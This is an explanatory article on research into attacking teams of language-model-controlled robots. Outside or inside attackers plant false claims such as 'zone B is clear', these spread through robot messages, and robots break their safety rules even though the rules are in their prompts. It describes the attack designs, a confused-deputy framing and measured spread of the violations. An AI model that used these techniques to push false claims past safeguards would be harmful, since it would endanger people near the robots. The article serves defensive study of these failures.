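# Why safety instructions in prompts do not stop robot teams from acting on unsafe claims

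## How language models run a robot team, and where the safety rules sit

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces the words likely to come next. Roboticists use these models as planners. A model can write out a sensible next action when given a goal in ordinary English, a list of what the robot can do and a description of what its sensors detect. Conventional software can then turn that action into motion. A robot team is several robots working on one task, with language models choosing their actions and writing the messages they send each other. A team can cover more ground than one robot and can combine different kinds of robots, such as a drone that checks high shelves and a four-legged robot that checks the aisles below.

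The people who build these teams also have to tell the robots what not to do, such as entering a certain zone, filming in a particular ward, or letting more than one robot touch the cargo. An easy place to put these rules is the text that the model reads before every decision. The part of that text that states the task's safety rules is called the safety prompt. How much the safety prompt can prevent depends on what else the model reads at the same time and on how one robot's messages reach another.

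### One decision step

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, write a single robot's decision at step *t* as a function:

$$(u_t, m_t) = g(x_t)$$

Here $g$ is the model, $u_t$ is one action and $m_t$ is an optional message. The input $x_t$ is everything the model reads at that step: the task instructions, the robot's own observations, a description of its abilities, the dialogue so far and any messages that have just arrived.

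In the five simulated tasks that Huang and colleagues built, a robot can move to a position, send a message to a named robot, switch on its camera, inspect a named object and receive evidence, or handle cargo. Each task allows only some of these actions, and only the designated carrier may handle hazardous cargo.

Suppose a warehouse has four robots and it is robot 2's turn to act. The software assembles a prompt containing robot 2's role, the format its actions must follow, its safety rules, its task of checking the shelves at the north end, its current position, a report that the corridor ahead is empty, a record of recent steps, and a message from robot 1. The model responds with a move command, coordinates, and a message telling robot 3 which aisle robot 2 is taking. A parser extracts the command, an executor passes it to the robot's control software, and the robot moves. The software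 then adds the new position to the next prompt and repeats the process. The model retains nothing between steps except what the software includes in the next prompt.

Some systems check the model's output before the robots move. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule-based checker between the models and the robots, but it tests only whether a plan has the right format and uses actions from a given list. That list can include moves that end in a collision, so the language model is still responsible for finding a safe plan.

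### Rules and messages share one text

A builder writes the standing instructions once, and the software includes them in the prompt at every step. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, an earlier paper from the same group as the five-task study, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept these instructions in a small structured text file for each robot. The file states the robot's role, the available actions, the permitted range of each action's parameters, and the safety constraints. It served as a lightweight guardrail, with no extra software monitoring the robots at run time.

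Builders of physical robots have also put safety rules in prompts. Google DeepMind's AutoRT, which ran more than 20 robots at once in office buildings, had a "Robot Constitution" in its prompt (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). The constitution combined rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with rules against, for example, handling sharp objects or interacting with people, and with reminders of what a one-armed robot cannot lift. The prompt described the model's role first, then listed the constitution, then described the scene. Ahn and colleagues warned that even correct prompting does not guarantee safety, and they added enforced rules, which apply whatever the model writes.

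NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory came to a similar view with ROSA, an assistant that lets operators run robots in plain language. Before each call to the model, ROSA's software joins the system prompts, tool descriptions, the model's working notes and the chat history, in that order. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) says that the system prompts work "more as heuristics than definitive rules", and that contradictory or ambiguous prompts can produce inconsistent behaviour.

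Part of the reason is that rules and messages reach the model joined as text in one context. Language models lack the separation that a database can enforce between commands and data, where the right kind of query ensures that nothing a user types into a form can run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can label outside content as data, or train a model to give its instructions priority. These measures make the model more likely to follow its instructions, but they don't guarantee it. A safety prompt may strongly influence the prediction, but it works the same way as the sentence from robot 1 later in the context, as part of the text the model predicts from.

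That prediction produces more text in a chatbot, but in a robot it can produce a movement. This is why Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, observe that ordinary semantic content acquires "physical authority" once it enters the control loop. An attacker who can change what the model relies on can influence the robot's movements without breaking into a motor controller.

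The prompt also has limited room, so software trims it. ROSA drops older chat messages when the history grows too long. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues kept a record of past states and actions but discarded past dialogue, which saved space and gave better plans. The drawback for safety is that a robot may see that a teammate crossed zone B ten steps ago, but not the message that sent it there.

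### Instructions and claims

A claim is a statement about the world or the task that can be true or false, such as "Zone B is clear", whereas "Enter zone B" is an instruction.

Suppose the safety prompt in the invented warehouse forbids robots to enter a zone while people are working in it, and a repair crew is working in zone B. A passer-by tells robot 2 to drive into zone B and ignore the crew. The model compares the request with the rule and refuses. A little later, robot 1 reports that the crew has left. Robot 2's route is shorter through zone B, and the rule permits entry to an empty zone, so robot 2 drives in without anyone having asked it to break a rule. But the crew is still there, and robot 2 has applied its rule correctly to a false claim.

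Robot 1's message is an unsafe claim, meaning a false or unsupported claim that leads to a rule violation if a robot acts on it. Robot 1 could have sent it without malicious intent, after misreading a camera image or inferring from an hour of silence that the crew had gone home.

Robots are more exposed to this problem than chatbots because many of their rules depend on the surroundings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move forward, which is harmless in open space but disastrous near a cliff or a person. A rule about such an action has to include a condition, and the model needs outside information about whether that condition holds.

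A better rule, such as "confirm that a zone is empty before entering it", helps when the robot can look for itself, and the inspect action exists for such cases. But much of what teammates report is out of the robot's sight, which is a large part of why it has teammates. If every robot re-inspects everything, the team loses most of the benefit of dividing the work. A rule to distrust unverified reports is hard to apply for a different reason, which is that the words "zone B is clear" look the same whether or not anyone checked.

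Huang and colleagues point out that robots coordinating in natural language use one channel for observations, suggestions, warnings, progress reports, approvals and requests to take over a job. Some sentences are both claims and instructions. For example, "The handoff is approved" is phrased as a statement, but it works as permission for the robot holding the item to let go.

### The confused deputy

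*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave computer security its name for a closely related failure. It tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a protected directory and let it write there so that it could update a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

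Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" because it held one permission from the company and another from the user, and had no way to state which one it was using. No single line of its code was at fault. His solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that a user can give the compiler only access the user already has.

A confused deputy is a trusted party that someone gets to use its authority on their behalf. Huang and colleagues start their experiments from this idea. A robot may well refuse a request from an outsider, who has no standing in the robot team. But if one robot repeats the outsider's claim in its own message, the next robot receives it as a teammate's report and may accept what it would have refused from a stranger.

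The parallel with Tymshare is inexact. There, authority was a permission that the operating system looked up, whereas in a robot team much of it is informal. It includes the weight a model gives a message sent under a teammate's name, which a builder cannot revoke the way an administrator revokes access to a file. The deputies can also form a chain, in which robot 1 makes a claim more credible and robot 2, which is free to move on its own, then drives into zone B. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fully fix this, so designers are left to limit how often it happens and how much damage it does.

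### Three ways to connect a team

How the builder connects the team determines which robots read a message and how much authority it has. At one extreme, each robot has its own model and the models exchange messages; at the other, one central model plans for the whole team. *COHERENT* (2024), a paper on teams of dissimilar robots, explains that dialogue makes prompts longer with each added robot and each round of messages. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) says that purely central planning cannot correct itself in the middle of a task. Hybrid designs try to avoid both problems.

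Chen and colleagues set out four arrangements. Huang and colleagues used three of them and left out the purely central one, because its robots never talk to each other and so can't pass a claim along. A single message from robot 1, "zone B is clear", can illustrate how a claim travels in each of the other three.

In peer messaging (DMAS, short for decentralized multi-agent system), robots message each other directly, without a central planner. They take turns, and in the original design each robot's prompt includes the earlier speakers' comments. The discussion continues until one robot ends it and writes out an action for everyone. For example, robot 1 writes that zone B is clear. Robot 2 reads this, plans a route through the zone and adds, "B is clear, I am taking the east aisle." Robot 3 now sees two statements that agree, although both rest on robot 1's word. Chen and colleagues noticed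 that robots in these dialogues often repeat what earlier speakers said, which would produce this kind of echo.

The planner-first design (HMAS-1, where H stands for hybrid) adds a central model that proposes a plan at the start of each round. The robots then settle the details by messaging each other as before. If the planner routes robot 2 around zone B, robot 1's message reaches robot 2 alongside that plan and reads like an update that the detour is no longer necessary. The planner does not review the change because its part of the round is over. Huang and colleagues suspected that the plan could even make such a message seem more authoritative, since robots may treat whatever continues an official plan as official too.

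In HMAS-2, robots do not message each other. A central model, the planner, assigns an action to each robot. Each robot's own model checks its assignment and sends back feedback, and the planner revises until every robot agrees. For example, robot 1 reports that zone B is clear, and the planner accepts the report and sends robot 2 through the zone. Robot 2 receives the assignment, but its prompt may never include the report behind it. Robot 2 can still object if its own sensors show people ahead. Otherwise, only the planner is in a position to question robot 1's report. The planner also receives information from the rest of the team, and its mistakes are passed on to every robot through the assignments.

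Chen and colleagues designed these arrangements to produce good plans efficiently, and they assumed that every model had full knowledge of the environment. Robots with full knowledge discuss what to do, but seldom need to rely on a teammate's account of the environment. The robots that Huang and colleagues studied work from local observations, so they also have to use the same channels to share facts.

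### Outside and inside attackers

An unsafe claim can start as an honest mistake, but in the security experiments an attacker plants it. There are two kinds of attacker, who differ in their position relative to the system.

An outside attacker can talk to only one exposed robot, the entry robot, in speech or text, as a visitor to the warehouse could. The attacker's words reach other robots only if the entry robot passes them on. The attacker cannot see the prompts, the other robots' positions or the state of the task. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker may have a rough idea of the team's architecture, which could come from public descriptions or patient observation.

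An inside attacker controls one robot on the team and sends messages as that robot. The attacker knows the robot's message format and has access to its observations and its part of the task, so does not need to persuade an entry robot. It is uncertain whether the other robots or the planner will act on these messages.

Neither attacker can alter the models, rewrite the low-level control software, tamper with the network that carries the messages or take over the central planner directly, so they can affect the rest of the team only through messages that look like normal work. Checking the sender's identity could expose an impostor, but it would not catch a genuine robot under an attacker's control or an honest entry robot repeating what a visitor told it. In both cases, the real robot 1 sends robot 2 a correctly formatted message about zone B with no evidence to support it. Huang and colleagues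 therefore argue that a team should judge each claim by its content and the evidence for it, whoever the sender is.

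## The main experiment: five robot tasks with and without safety rules in the prompt

The five-task study that Huang and colleagues released in August 2026 compares robot teams with and without safety rules in their prompts. Both versions of the prompt give a robot the same role, actions and job, and they differ only in whether they include the section with the task's safety rules. An attacker then makes unsafe claims to the team, while the software logs which robots repeat them, which robots act on them and which rules the robots break.

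### Robots, tasks and models

The experiments ran in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. Most of the robots are copies of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged commercial robot, and one task adds three small Crazyflie drones. Commands travel through ROS 2, messaging software that real robots also use, which should make it easier to move the setup to hardware.

| Task | Team | Communication | Violations that count | Unsafe action slots |
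|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol | 6 ground robots | Peer messaging | Leaving an assigned zone | 6 |
| Hospital | 3 ground robots | Peer messaging | Entering a protected area, using a camera there | 5 |
| Hazardous cargo escort | 5 ground robots | Peer messaging | Breaking formation, handling cargo without permission | 6 |
| Air and ground patrol | 6 ground robots, 3 drones | Planner first, planner in the loop | Leaving an assigned zone | 9 |
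| Secure handoff | 8 ground robots | Planner first, planner in the loop | False reports, unauthorised handoffs, mismatched items | 12 |

Three tasks have one communication design each and two have two, which makes seven combinations of task and design. The experiment tested each combination with three language models, two kinds of attacker and two prompts, for a total of 84 conditions. The reported totals correspond to five runs per condition, or about 420 runs.

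They chose two of the models because commercial Go2 robots have used them or their close relatives. They chose GPT-3.5-Turbo because earlier researchers had attacked a Go2 with GPT-3.5 built in. They added Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Qwen3 family, because Unitree's technical staff told them that the Go2-Air now on sale in China runs on Qwen3. GPT-4o represents a more capable planner.

### Measuring one robot and measuring a team

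The local safety score, $S_{sec}$, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a single robot resists requests that break its rules. The test, which Huang and colleagues describe in their earlier paper, uses BadRobot, a published set of requests designed to make robots misbehave. They adapted the requests to the actions in their own tasks and tested only one robot, because all the robots on a team share the same prompt logic. Two companion scores, one for carrying out harmless actions and one for following the team's communication protocol, show whether the rules make a robot less useful.

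None of this involves a teammate. To measure what a whole team does, the authors list in advance every violation that a task makes possible. Each entry on the list is an unsafe action slot, such as robot 3 using its camera in a protected room. The action spread score, $C_{act}$, then adds up the violations and divides by the number of slots:

$$C_{act} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\ \max_{e \in E_q}\ v(e)\,w(e)$$

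$Q$ is the set of slots and $E_q$ is the set of violations logged for slot $q$. A slot without violations contributes zero. Each violation $e$ has a severity $v(e)$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w(e)$ that depends on how far the claim travelled. The weight is 1 if the violation is by the entry robot or a robot that heard the claim directly from it, and increases by 1 for each additional robot that passed the claim on. Camera violations in the hospital get one extra step, because the robot has to drive into the area before it can film there.

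Suppose a warehouse has four robots and each must stay in its own zone, which gives four slots. A visitor tells robot 1 that zone B is clear. Robot 1 stays where it is but passes the claim to robots 2 and 4. Robot 2 drives into zone B, for a product of 1 × 1 = 1, and repeats the claim to robot 3. Robot 3 drives in too, and its product is 1 × 2 = 2. Robot 4 edges over the line and turns back, which earns a severity of 0.5 and a product of 0.5. The score is

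$$C_{act} = \frac{0 + 1 + 2 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

If robot 4 had instead received the claim from robot 3 and driven all the way in, its product would have been 3 and the team's score 6/4 = 1.5, even though robot 1 never left its zone. $C_{act}$ is therefore not a percentage, and it can exceed 1 even when some robots broke no rule. When the attacker controls a robot, the calculation excludes that robot's own actions.

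Uptake measures how robots respond to the unsafe claim before any violation occurs. Each time a message containing the claim reaches a robot, the response counts as uptake if the robot accepts the claim, repeats it, forwards it or uses it in planning. A refusal, a request for authorisation or a bare acknowledgement does not count. The uptake rate is the share of these deliveries that led to uptake.

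### What the rules changed on average

Adding the safety rules raised the average $S_{sec}$ from 65.52 to 91.35 without making the robots less useful in ordinary work. The score for harmless actions went from 88.45 to 88.89, and the score for following the communication protocol went from 97.59 to 97.89. A builder who tested robots one at a time would conclude that the rules work well.

The rules helped the teams much less. With rules, average $C_{act}$ fell from 0.645 to 0.484 against an outside attacker and from 0.878 to 0.618 against an inside attacker. Teams with rules facing an inside attacker therefore did only slightly better than teams without rules facing an outside one.

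Without rules, $S_{sec}$ was 34.48 points short of a perfect score, and with rules it was 8.65 points short. The rules therefore removed about 75% of this local shortfall, but only 25% of the spread from an outside attacker and 30% of the spread from an inside attacker.

The $S_{sec}$ and $C_{act}$ percentages should be compared with care because $S_{sec}$ averages the verdicts on separate requests, while $C_{act}$ accumulates over a whole run, in which the attacker can try more than once. A round is one message from the attacker or one delivery inside the team. With an outside attacker and the rules in place, runs lasted between 27 and 123 rounds on average, depending on the task and model.

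Repetition alone makes a local improvement look smaller. If a robot has a 65.52% chance of resisting each of ten independent requests, it has a 1% chance of resisting them all. Raising the chance per request to 91.35% raises the chance of resisting all ten to 40%. The failure rate per request drops by 75%, but the probability of at least one failure drops by only roughly 40%, from 99% to 60%. This is only an illustration, since real requests are not independent, but some of the gap between 75% and 25 to 30% would probably appear even if the robots never spoke to each other.

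Better evidence that communication matters comes from comparing teams whose robots are equally safe on their own. Averaging the scores that Huang and colleagues published for each condition gives the following breakdown of $C_{act}$:

| | Outside attacker, no rules | Outside attacker, rules | Inside attacker, no rules | Inside attacker, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.645 | 0.484 | 0.878 | 0.618 |
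| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Peer messaging | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Planner first | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Planner in the loop | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The two planner designs ran the same two tasks with the same three models. A robot's local safety score is also the same under both designs, since the test involves no teammates. Yet with the rules in place and an outside attacker, $C_{act}$ was 0.58 when the planner only made an opening proposal and 0.16 when every report went through the planner. Changing the route that messages take made more difference than adding the rules did. The rules were also more effective with the planner in the loop, where they cut the spread from an outside attacker by 60%, compared with 16% in the planner-first design. (The peer messaging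 row is harder to compare with the others because it covers different tasks.)

The models differ just as much. With rules, GPT-4o and Qwen3 have almost the same average $S_{sec}$, 98.7 and 97.2, but against an inside attacker their $C_{act}$ is 0.34 and 0.64. As a single robot, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained the most from the rules, going from 43.1 to 78.2, but its $C_{act}$ fell by just 16% against an outside attacker and 7% against an inside one. GPT-4o gained the least as a single robot, because it started at 82.1, but its $C_{act}$ fell by 45% and 60%. The average effect is therefore modest because the rules worked fairly well in a team for one model and much less well for the other two. A buyer could not have identified that one model from single-robot tests.

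The result does not seem to depend on the choice of weights in $C_{act}$. With the rules, the unweighted share of slots with a violation fell from 62% to 47% for an outside attacker and from 79% to 54% for an inside attacker, about the same proportional effect as in $C_{act}$. Robots without the rules may have committed some violations because they did not know the actions were forbidden. Robots with the rules had them in the prompt at every step, yet their teams still committed about half of the possible violations.

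### Where in the chain the rules take effect

The peer messaging tasks give the simplest view of where a claim meets resistance. The authors measured an outside attack there at three points.

An endorsement occurs when the entry robot turns the attacker's claim into a message of its own and at least one teammate accepts, repeats or acts on it. This happened in 96.7% of cases without the rules and 92.9% with them, so the rules made almost no difference at the point where the claim entered the team. A plausible reason is that the entry robot is only passing on a status report. A rule against leaving a zone does not cover reporting that the zone is clear.

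An endorsed claim counted as activated if a later message led to a violation, a bypassed constraint or further forwarding. The activation rate was 100% with and without the safety rules. This test is lenient, since a single forwarded message is enough. The result shows that endorsed claims were passed on or acted on, but not that every run ended with a robot breaking a rule.

The rules reduced uptake from 88.4% to 57.5% of deliveries, with robots more often turning a claim down, asking for authorisation or acknowledging it without using it. Elsewhere the paper gives 90.1% and 63.8% for the same stage, probably because the authors averaged the results differently, but the drop is large in both versions.

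Endorsement stayed above 90% despite the large fall in uptake because endorsement needs only one teammate to take up the claim, while uptake counts every delivery. If each of five teammates independently took up a claim 57.5% of the time, at least one would do so in about 99% of cases. That robot can then pass the claim on, and a robot that declined it once may hear it again from another teammate. Across all the designs, an average of 86% of a team's robots eventually accepted an outside attacker's claim with the rules, compared with 92% without them.

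An inside attacker skips the endorsement stage. In peer messaging, every message from the controlled robot got a response, and between 96.2% and 100% of those messages led the recipient to act, send a further message or pass the claim on. The rules seemed to slow these attacks. Averaged over all designs, an inside attacker's claim reached its widest uptake after 26.8 rounds with the rules and 13.2 without them. For an outside attacker, the figures were 38.6 and 37.3, almost no change. The widest uptake was a little smaller with the rules, so these times are not strictly comparable.

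The designs with a planner resisted outside claims better when the claims first came in. In the planner-first design, endorsement was 59.1% without safety rules and 45.5% with them. With the planner in the loop, it was 34.1% without rules and 30.4% with them, so most outside claims failed early in both cases.

Huang and colleagues explain their results by saying that the rules make a robot better at recognising when a request would break them, but don't require later messages to include evidence. A teammate can still send a report or an approval without proof that somebody checked.

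The endorsement and activation figures fit this explanation well. The uptake figures fit it less well, because the rules changed how robots treated incoming claims as well as requests. This is still consistent with the explanation if recipients used the same local judgement. A robot can decline a suggested move that its own rule forbids, but it has less reason to decline when a false report makes the move look permitted, as in the repair crew example. The stage figures do not include robots' reasons for declining, so they do not show how often each situation arose.

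The main experiment compared prompts with and without a set of task rules, but it did not test a prompt whose only addition was an instruction to demand evidence for a teammate's claims. The results therefore show the effect of ordinary safety rules, which may be smaller than the effect of the best possible prompt. A smaller experiment tested the role of missing evidence more directly, using separate software to label unverified claims before delivery.

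### Limits of the study

The paper lists noisy perception, drifting position estimates, network delays, the limits of real motors and people stepping in among the things its simulation leaves out. It is hard to say how these would change the results. A real robot might see the repair crew and stop, or its camera might be so poor that it relies on teammates even more.

Each condition has only five runs, and the slots within a run are not independent because the robots share one conversation. The result for a single condition can therefore easily be inaccurate. The overall averages are more reliable because each uses about 105 runs, but the paper gives no margins of error for them.

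The authors also designed the measures themselves, partly because the field has no common standard. Other researchers might choose different severities or a stricter definition of activation. Every run involved a deliberate attack with follow-up attempts, so the results show how well the rules hold up against someone trying to defeat them. They are little evidence of how often one robot's honest mistake would spread through a team during normal work.

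There is little other research to check the results against. Liu and colleagues counted 58 published attacks on robots and similar systems up to mid-August 2026. Only four concerned communication between robots or agents, and two of those are the papers by Huang's group. The survey also found that much of the field still tests mainly in simulation.

### Would newer models do better?

All three models were well behind the frontier by late 2026, and no outside group appears to have repeated the comparison with these or newer models. The rules helped GPT-4o much more than GPT-3.5-Turbo. If that difference reflects general capability, current models might benefit even more from them.

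The group's earlier work gives some reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on one patrol task with safety rules in the prompt. It had a perfect local safety score of 100, but scored 0.62 on an earlier measure of spread that runs from 0 to 1, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.69. They did not test GPT-5.1 without the rules, so the effect of the rules on that model is unknown.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated four drones defending an area against intruders, and in some episodes one drone sent false reports of an intruder's position. When a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, commanded the team, intruders got through in 15 of 60 episodes with honest reports and 22 of 60 with false ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol in command, the figures were 8 and 4. False reports did not visibly weaken the stronger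 model's defence, although the experiment doesn't show whether it recognised them or planned well enough to succeed despite them. The false reports were altered coordinates rather than sentences about what a teammate had checked or approved, and the experiment did not compare results with and without safety rules.

The same experiment did test a prompt warning against a different kind of deception, in which intruders looked like birds. Without the warning, GPT-6.1 Sol as commander left them without a pursuer in 61% of its decisions. Adding one sentence saying that some intruders might be disguised as birds reduced this to 25%. With the same warning, the cheap commander still left them without a pursuer in 42% of its decisions. Evidently, a warning can help a strong model a great deal when it names the trick in advance.

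Good results on single-robot tests are weaker evidence about robot teams. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for how models understand and respond to physical risks, gives Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra harm scores between 0 and 1.3, while one model built for robots scores as high as 83.5. These scores measure something closer to $S_{sec}$ than to $C_{act}$, and Qwen3 had an $S_{sec}$ of 97.2 while its teams were spreading false claims. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies false claims in robot teams, but it starts from a model that an attacker has already manipulated and tests whether the team can contain the damage.

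Prompts can also warn agents that ideas can spread between them. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of text-only agents, found such a warning effective, and Ullah and colleagues describe the agents that received it as nearly immune. But the warning worked by alerting agents to messages that ask the reader to pass them on. A claim such as "Zone B is clear" contains no such request, and a robot repeats it because sharing that kind of information is part of its job.

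## Warehouse patrol: robots that refuse direct requests still spread false reports

A patrol robot in these experiments has one safety rule, to stay in its assigned zone. It has no camera or cargo to misuse, so a violation is easy to recognise. Patrol is also the only job that Huang's group ran under all three communication designs, so it best shows how the route of a message changes what a safety prompt can prevent.

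### The May 2026 experiment

In May 2026, three months before the five-task study, Huang and colleagues published an experiment with patrol teams whose robots messaged each other directly. Every robot's safety prompt included the zone rule, and the attacker could talk only to Robot 0, the entry robot. The software separately logged when a robot adopted the attacker's message and when it crossed a boundary.

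The attacker in the May experiment relied mainly on jailbreak prompts, written to make a model act against its rules, while the August study used claims that look like ordinary coordination. The May results therefore mix the effects of false claims and manipulative instructions, which makes them weaker evidence about claims alone. Every team in the May experiment also had the rules, so the results can show what gets past a safety prompt but not how much the prompt prevents.

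Two of its measures need some explanation. Obedience describes only Robot 0. For each attacker input $k$, $\text{ACCEPT}(k)$ is 1 if Robot 0 agrees to the input and 0 otherwise, and $\text{EXEC}(k)$ is 1 if Robot 0 carries out the violation. Obedience is then

$$O = \frac{\sum_k \text{EXEC}(k)\,\text{ACCEPT}(k)}{\sum_k \text{ACCEPT}(k)}$$

This fraction excludes inputs that Robot 0 turned down. Suppose an attacker makes ten requests, and Robot 0 turns down eight and acts on the two it accepts. Its obedience is 2/2 = 1.00, although it obeyed only a fifth of the requests. The highest obedience in the paper, 1.00 for the model Kimi-K2 on the hazardous cargo task, therefore doesn't mean that the robot did everything the attacker asked. Huang and colleagues also define a plain acceptance rate and a plain execution rate, which would show how often the robot accepted requests and acted on them,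 but their results tables give only $O$.

Infectiousness describes the other robots:

$$C_{inf} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq 0} \frac{s_i}{Z_i}$$

$N$ is the number of robots in the team. The score $s_i$ is the sum of the weights for each kind of violation that robot $i$ committed. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and is higher if the message reached robot $i$ through other robots than if it came directly from Robot 0. $Z_i$ is the highest score robot $i$ could get in its role, so violations it cannot commit don't count against it.

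A robot that breaks no rule adds zero to the sum, and no robot can add more than 1. An infectiousness of 0.69 therefore means that, on average, at least 69% of the other robots left their zones. Unlike $C_{act}$, infectiousness cannot exceed 1 and leaves out the entry robot, so the numbers in the two papers are not directly comparable.

The patrol results for the five models were as follows:

| Model | Local safety score | Obedience | Infectiousness | Rounds per run |
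|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 11.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 77.1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.1 both had perfect local scores, but in both cases well over half of the other robots still left their zones. Kimi-K2 had the lowest infectiousness and the second-lowest local score. Five models are too few to conclude that the two measures are unrelated.

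A perfect local score did not protect even Robot 0. Its obedience with GPT-5.1 was 0.77, so it carried out most of the inputs it accepted. This may be partly because the attacker in a patrol run could keep trying. The local score also depends on the version of the test. GPT-3.5-Turbo's patrol score fell from 100 in May to 81.7 in August, while GPT-4o's rose from 91.2 to 100, so small differences between models probably mean little.

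GPT-5.1 had the shortest runs, averaging 4.4 rounds. This may be because it follows the team's messaging protocol more reliably than GPT-3.5-Turbo (protocol compliance scores of 100 and 88.2), so fewer messages, including harmful ones, go astray. Huang and colleagues also found that long forwarding chains were more common with the more advanced models than with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Most violations followed a forwarded message

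Huang and colleagues traced 832 unsafe events to their triggers to find out how much of the damage came from Robot 0 and how much from its teammates. Forwarded messages triggered 512 events (61.5%), and Robot 0 triggered the other 320 directly. The message had been passed from one robot to another at least three times in 368 events (44.2%) and at least five times in 86 events (10.3%).

The paper's text presents the 44.2% and 10.3% as shares of runs, but the note under the table bases them on counts of events, and 368 out of 832 is 44.2%. A long run can contain many events, so the share of runs in which a message got three hops away could be much higher or lower. The paper also does not specify which tasks and models went into the 832.

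The split between direct and forwarded triggers doesn't depend on that confusion. It means a safeguard that only stopped Robot 0 from moving where it shouldn't would not have prevented most of these events, because they began with a robot's message.

The paper's third measure, stealthiness, is the share of all messages in a run that the robots sent each other. On patrol it ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. The term is too strong, because these values show only that the attacker wrote a minority of the messages. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a supervisor or a monitoring program would have noticed anything.

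### Ground patrol with and without the rules

In the August study, Huang and colleagues again used peer messaging, but they ran their ground patrol both with and without the rules, a comparison missing from the May experiment.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{sec}$, no rules | 35.0 | 100 | 55.0 |
| $S_{sec}$, rules | 81.7 | 100 | 98.3 |
| $C_{act}$, outside attacker, no rules | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
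| $C_{act}$, outside attacker, rules | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| $C_{act}$, inside attacker, no rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $C_{act}$, inside attacker, rules | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The rules raised Qwen3's local score by 43 points, to nearly perfect, but its $C_{act}$ against an outside attacker barely changed, from 1.03 to 0.97. On average, 5.6 of the six robots left their zones, the same number as without the rules.

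GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Its local score was 100 both with and without the rules, but its team improved the most, with $C_{act}$ falling from 1.00 to 0.27. Over five runs with six robots, the rules reduced boundary crossings from 30 out of a possible 30 to 8. The local test therefore underestimated how much the rules would help GPT-4o's team, and it overestimated their benefit for the model that had a large local gain but little improvement in the team.

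The rules also slowed the attack on GPT-4o's team. The first violation came in round 10 on average, compared with round 4 without the rules, and a run lasted 69.4 rounds instead of 21. Resistance partly explains the extra length, because the software keeps trying until it reaches its targets or hits a limit. The longer runs do mean that GPT-4o's robots held out through many more messages than Qwen3's, whose runs lasted about 30 rounds.

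GPT-3.5-Turbo's $C_{act}$ against an outside attacker was slightly higher with the rules than without them. The difference amounts to two violations out of 30 slots and, with five runs per condition, is most likely due to chance. Against an inside attacker, the rules made no difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo or Qwen3, as every robot under attack left its zone in every run. GPT-4o's team kept some of its protection against an inside attacker, though its $C_{act}$ was about twice as high as against an outside attacker.

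### Taking up a claim without acting on it

In all five runs with the rules, all six of GPT-4o's robots took up the outside attacker's claim at some point, so their better results did not come from rejecting it. The same was true of the other two models' robots, with and without the rules. Across these conditions, $C_{act}$ ranged from 0.27 to 1.03 even though uptake was always complete.

GPT-4o and Qwen3 therefore differed in whether their robots moved because of a claim they had accepted. The patrol rule has no exception for a neighbouring zone that seems to need attention, so a robot can accept a report about the next zone and still stay in its own. GPT-4o's robots mostly did that when the rule was in their prompt. Qwen3's robots may have treated the same report as a change to their assignment, so that moving did not conflict with the rule as they interpreted it. The logs record only messages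 and actions, so they cannot confirm this.

Uptake measures belief only loosely. Huang and colleagues infer it from what a robot writes and does, and a robot that passes on a report it doubts still counts. The count is also cumulative. All six robots took up the claim at some point in the run, but some may have dropped it later.

The August paper treats uptake as a latent risk for later rounds, even if the robots stay where they belong. An experiment with text-only agents gives this view some support. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents each held a piece of evidence and had to work out a fact together. After an agent with a key piece lied about it, honest agents could keep relaying the false evidence even when the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the wrong answer, but the group became uncertain and did not find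 the right one.

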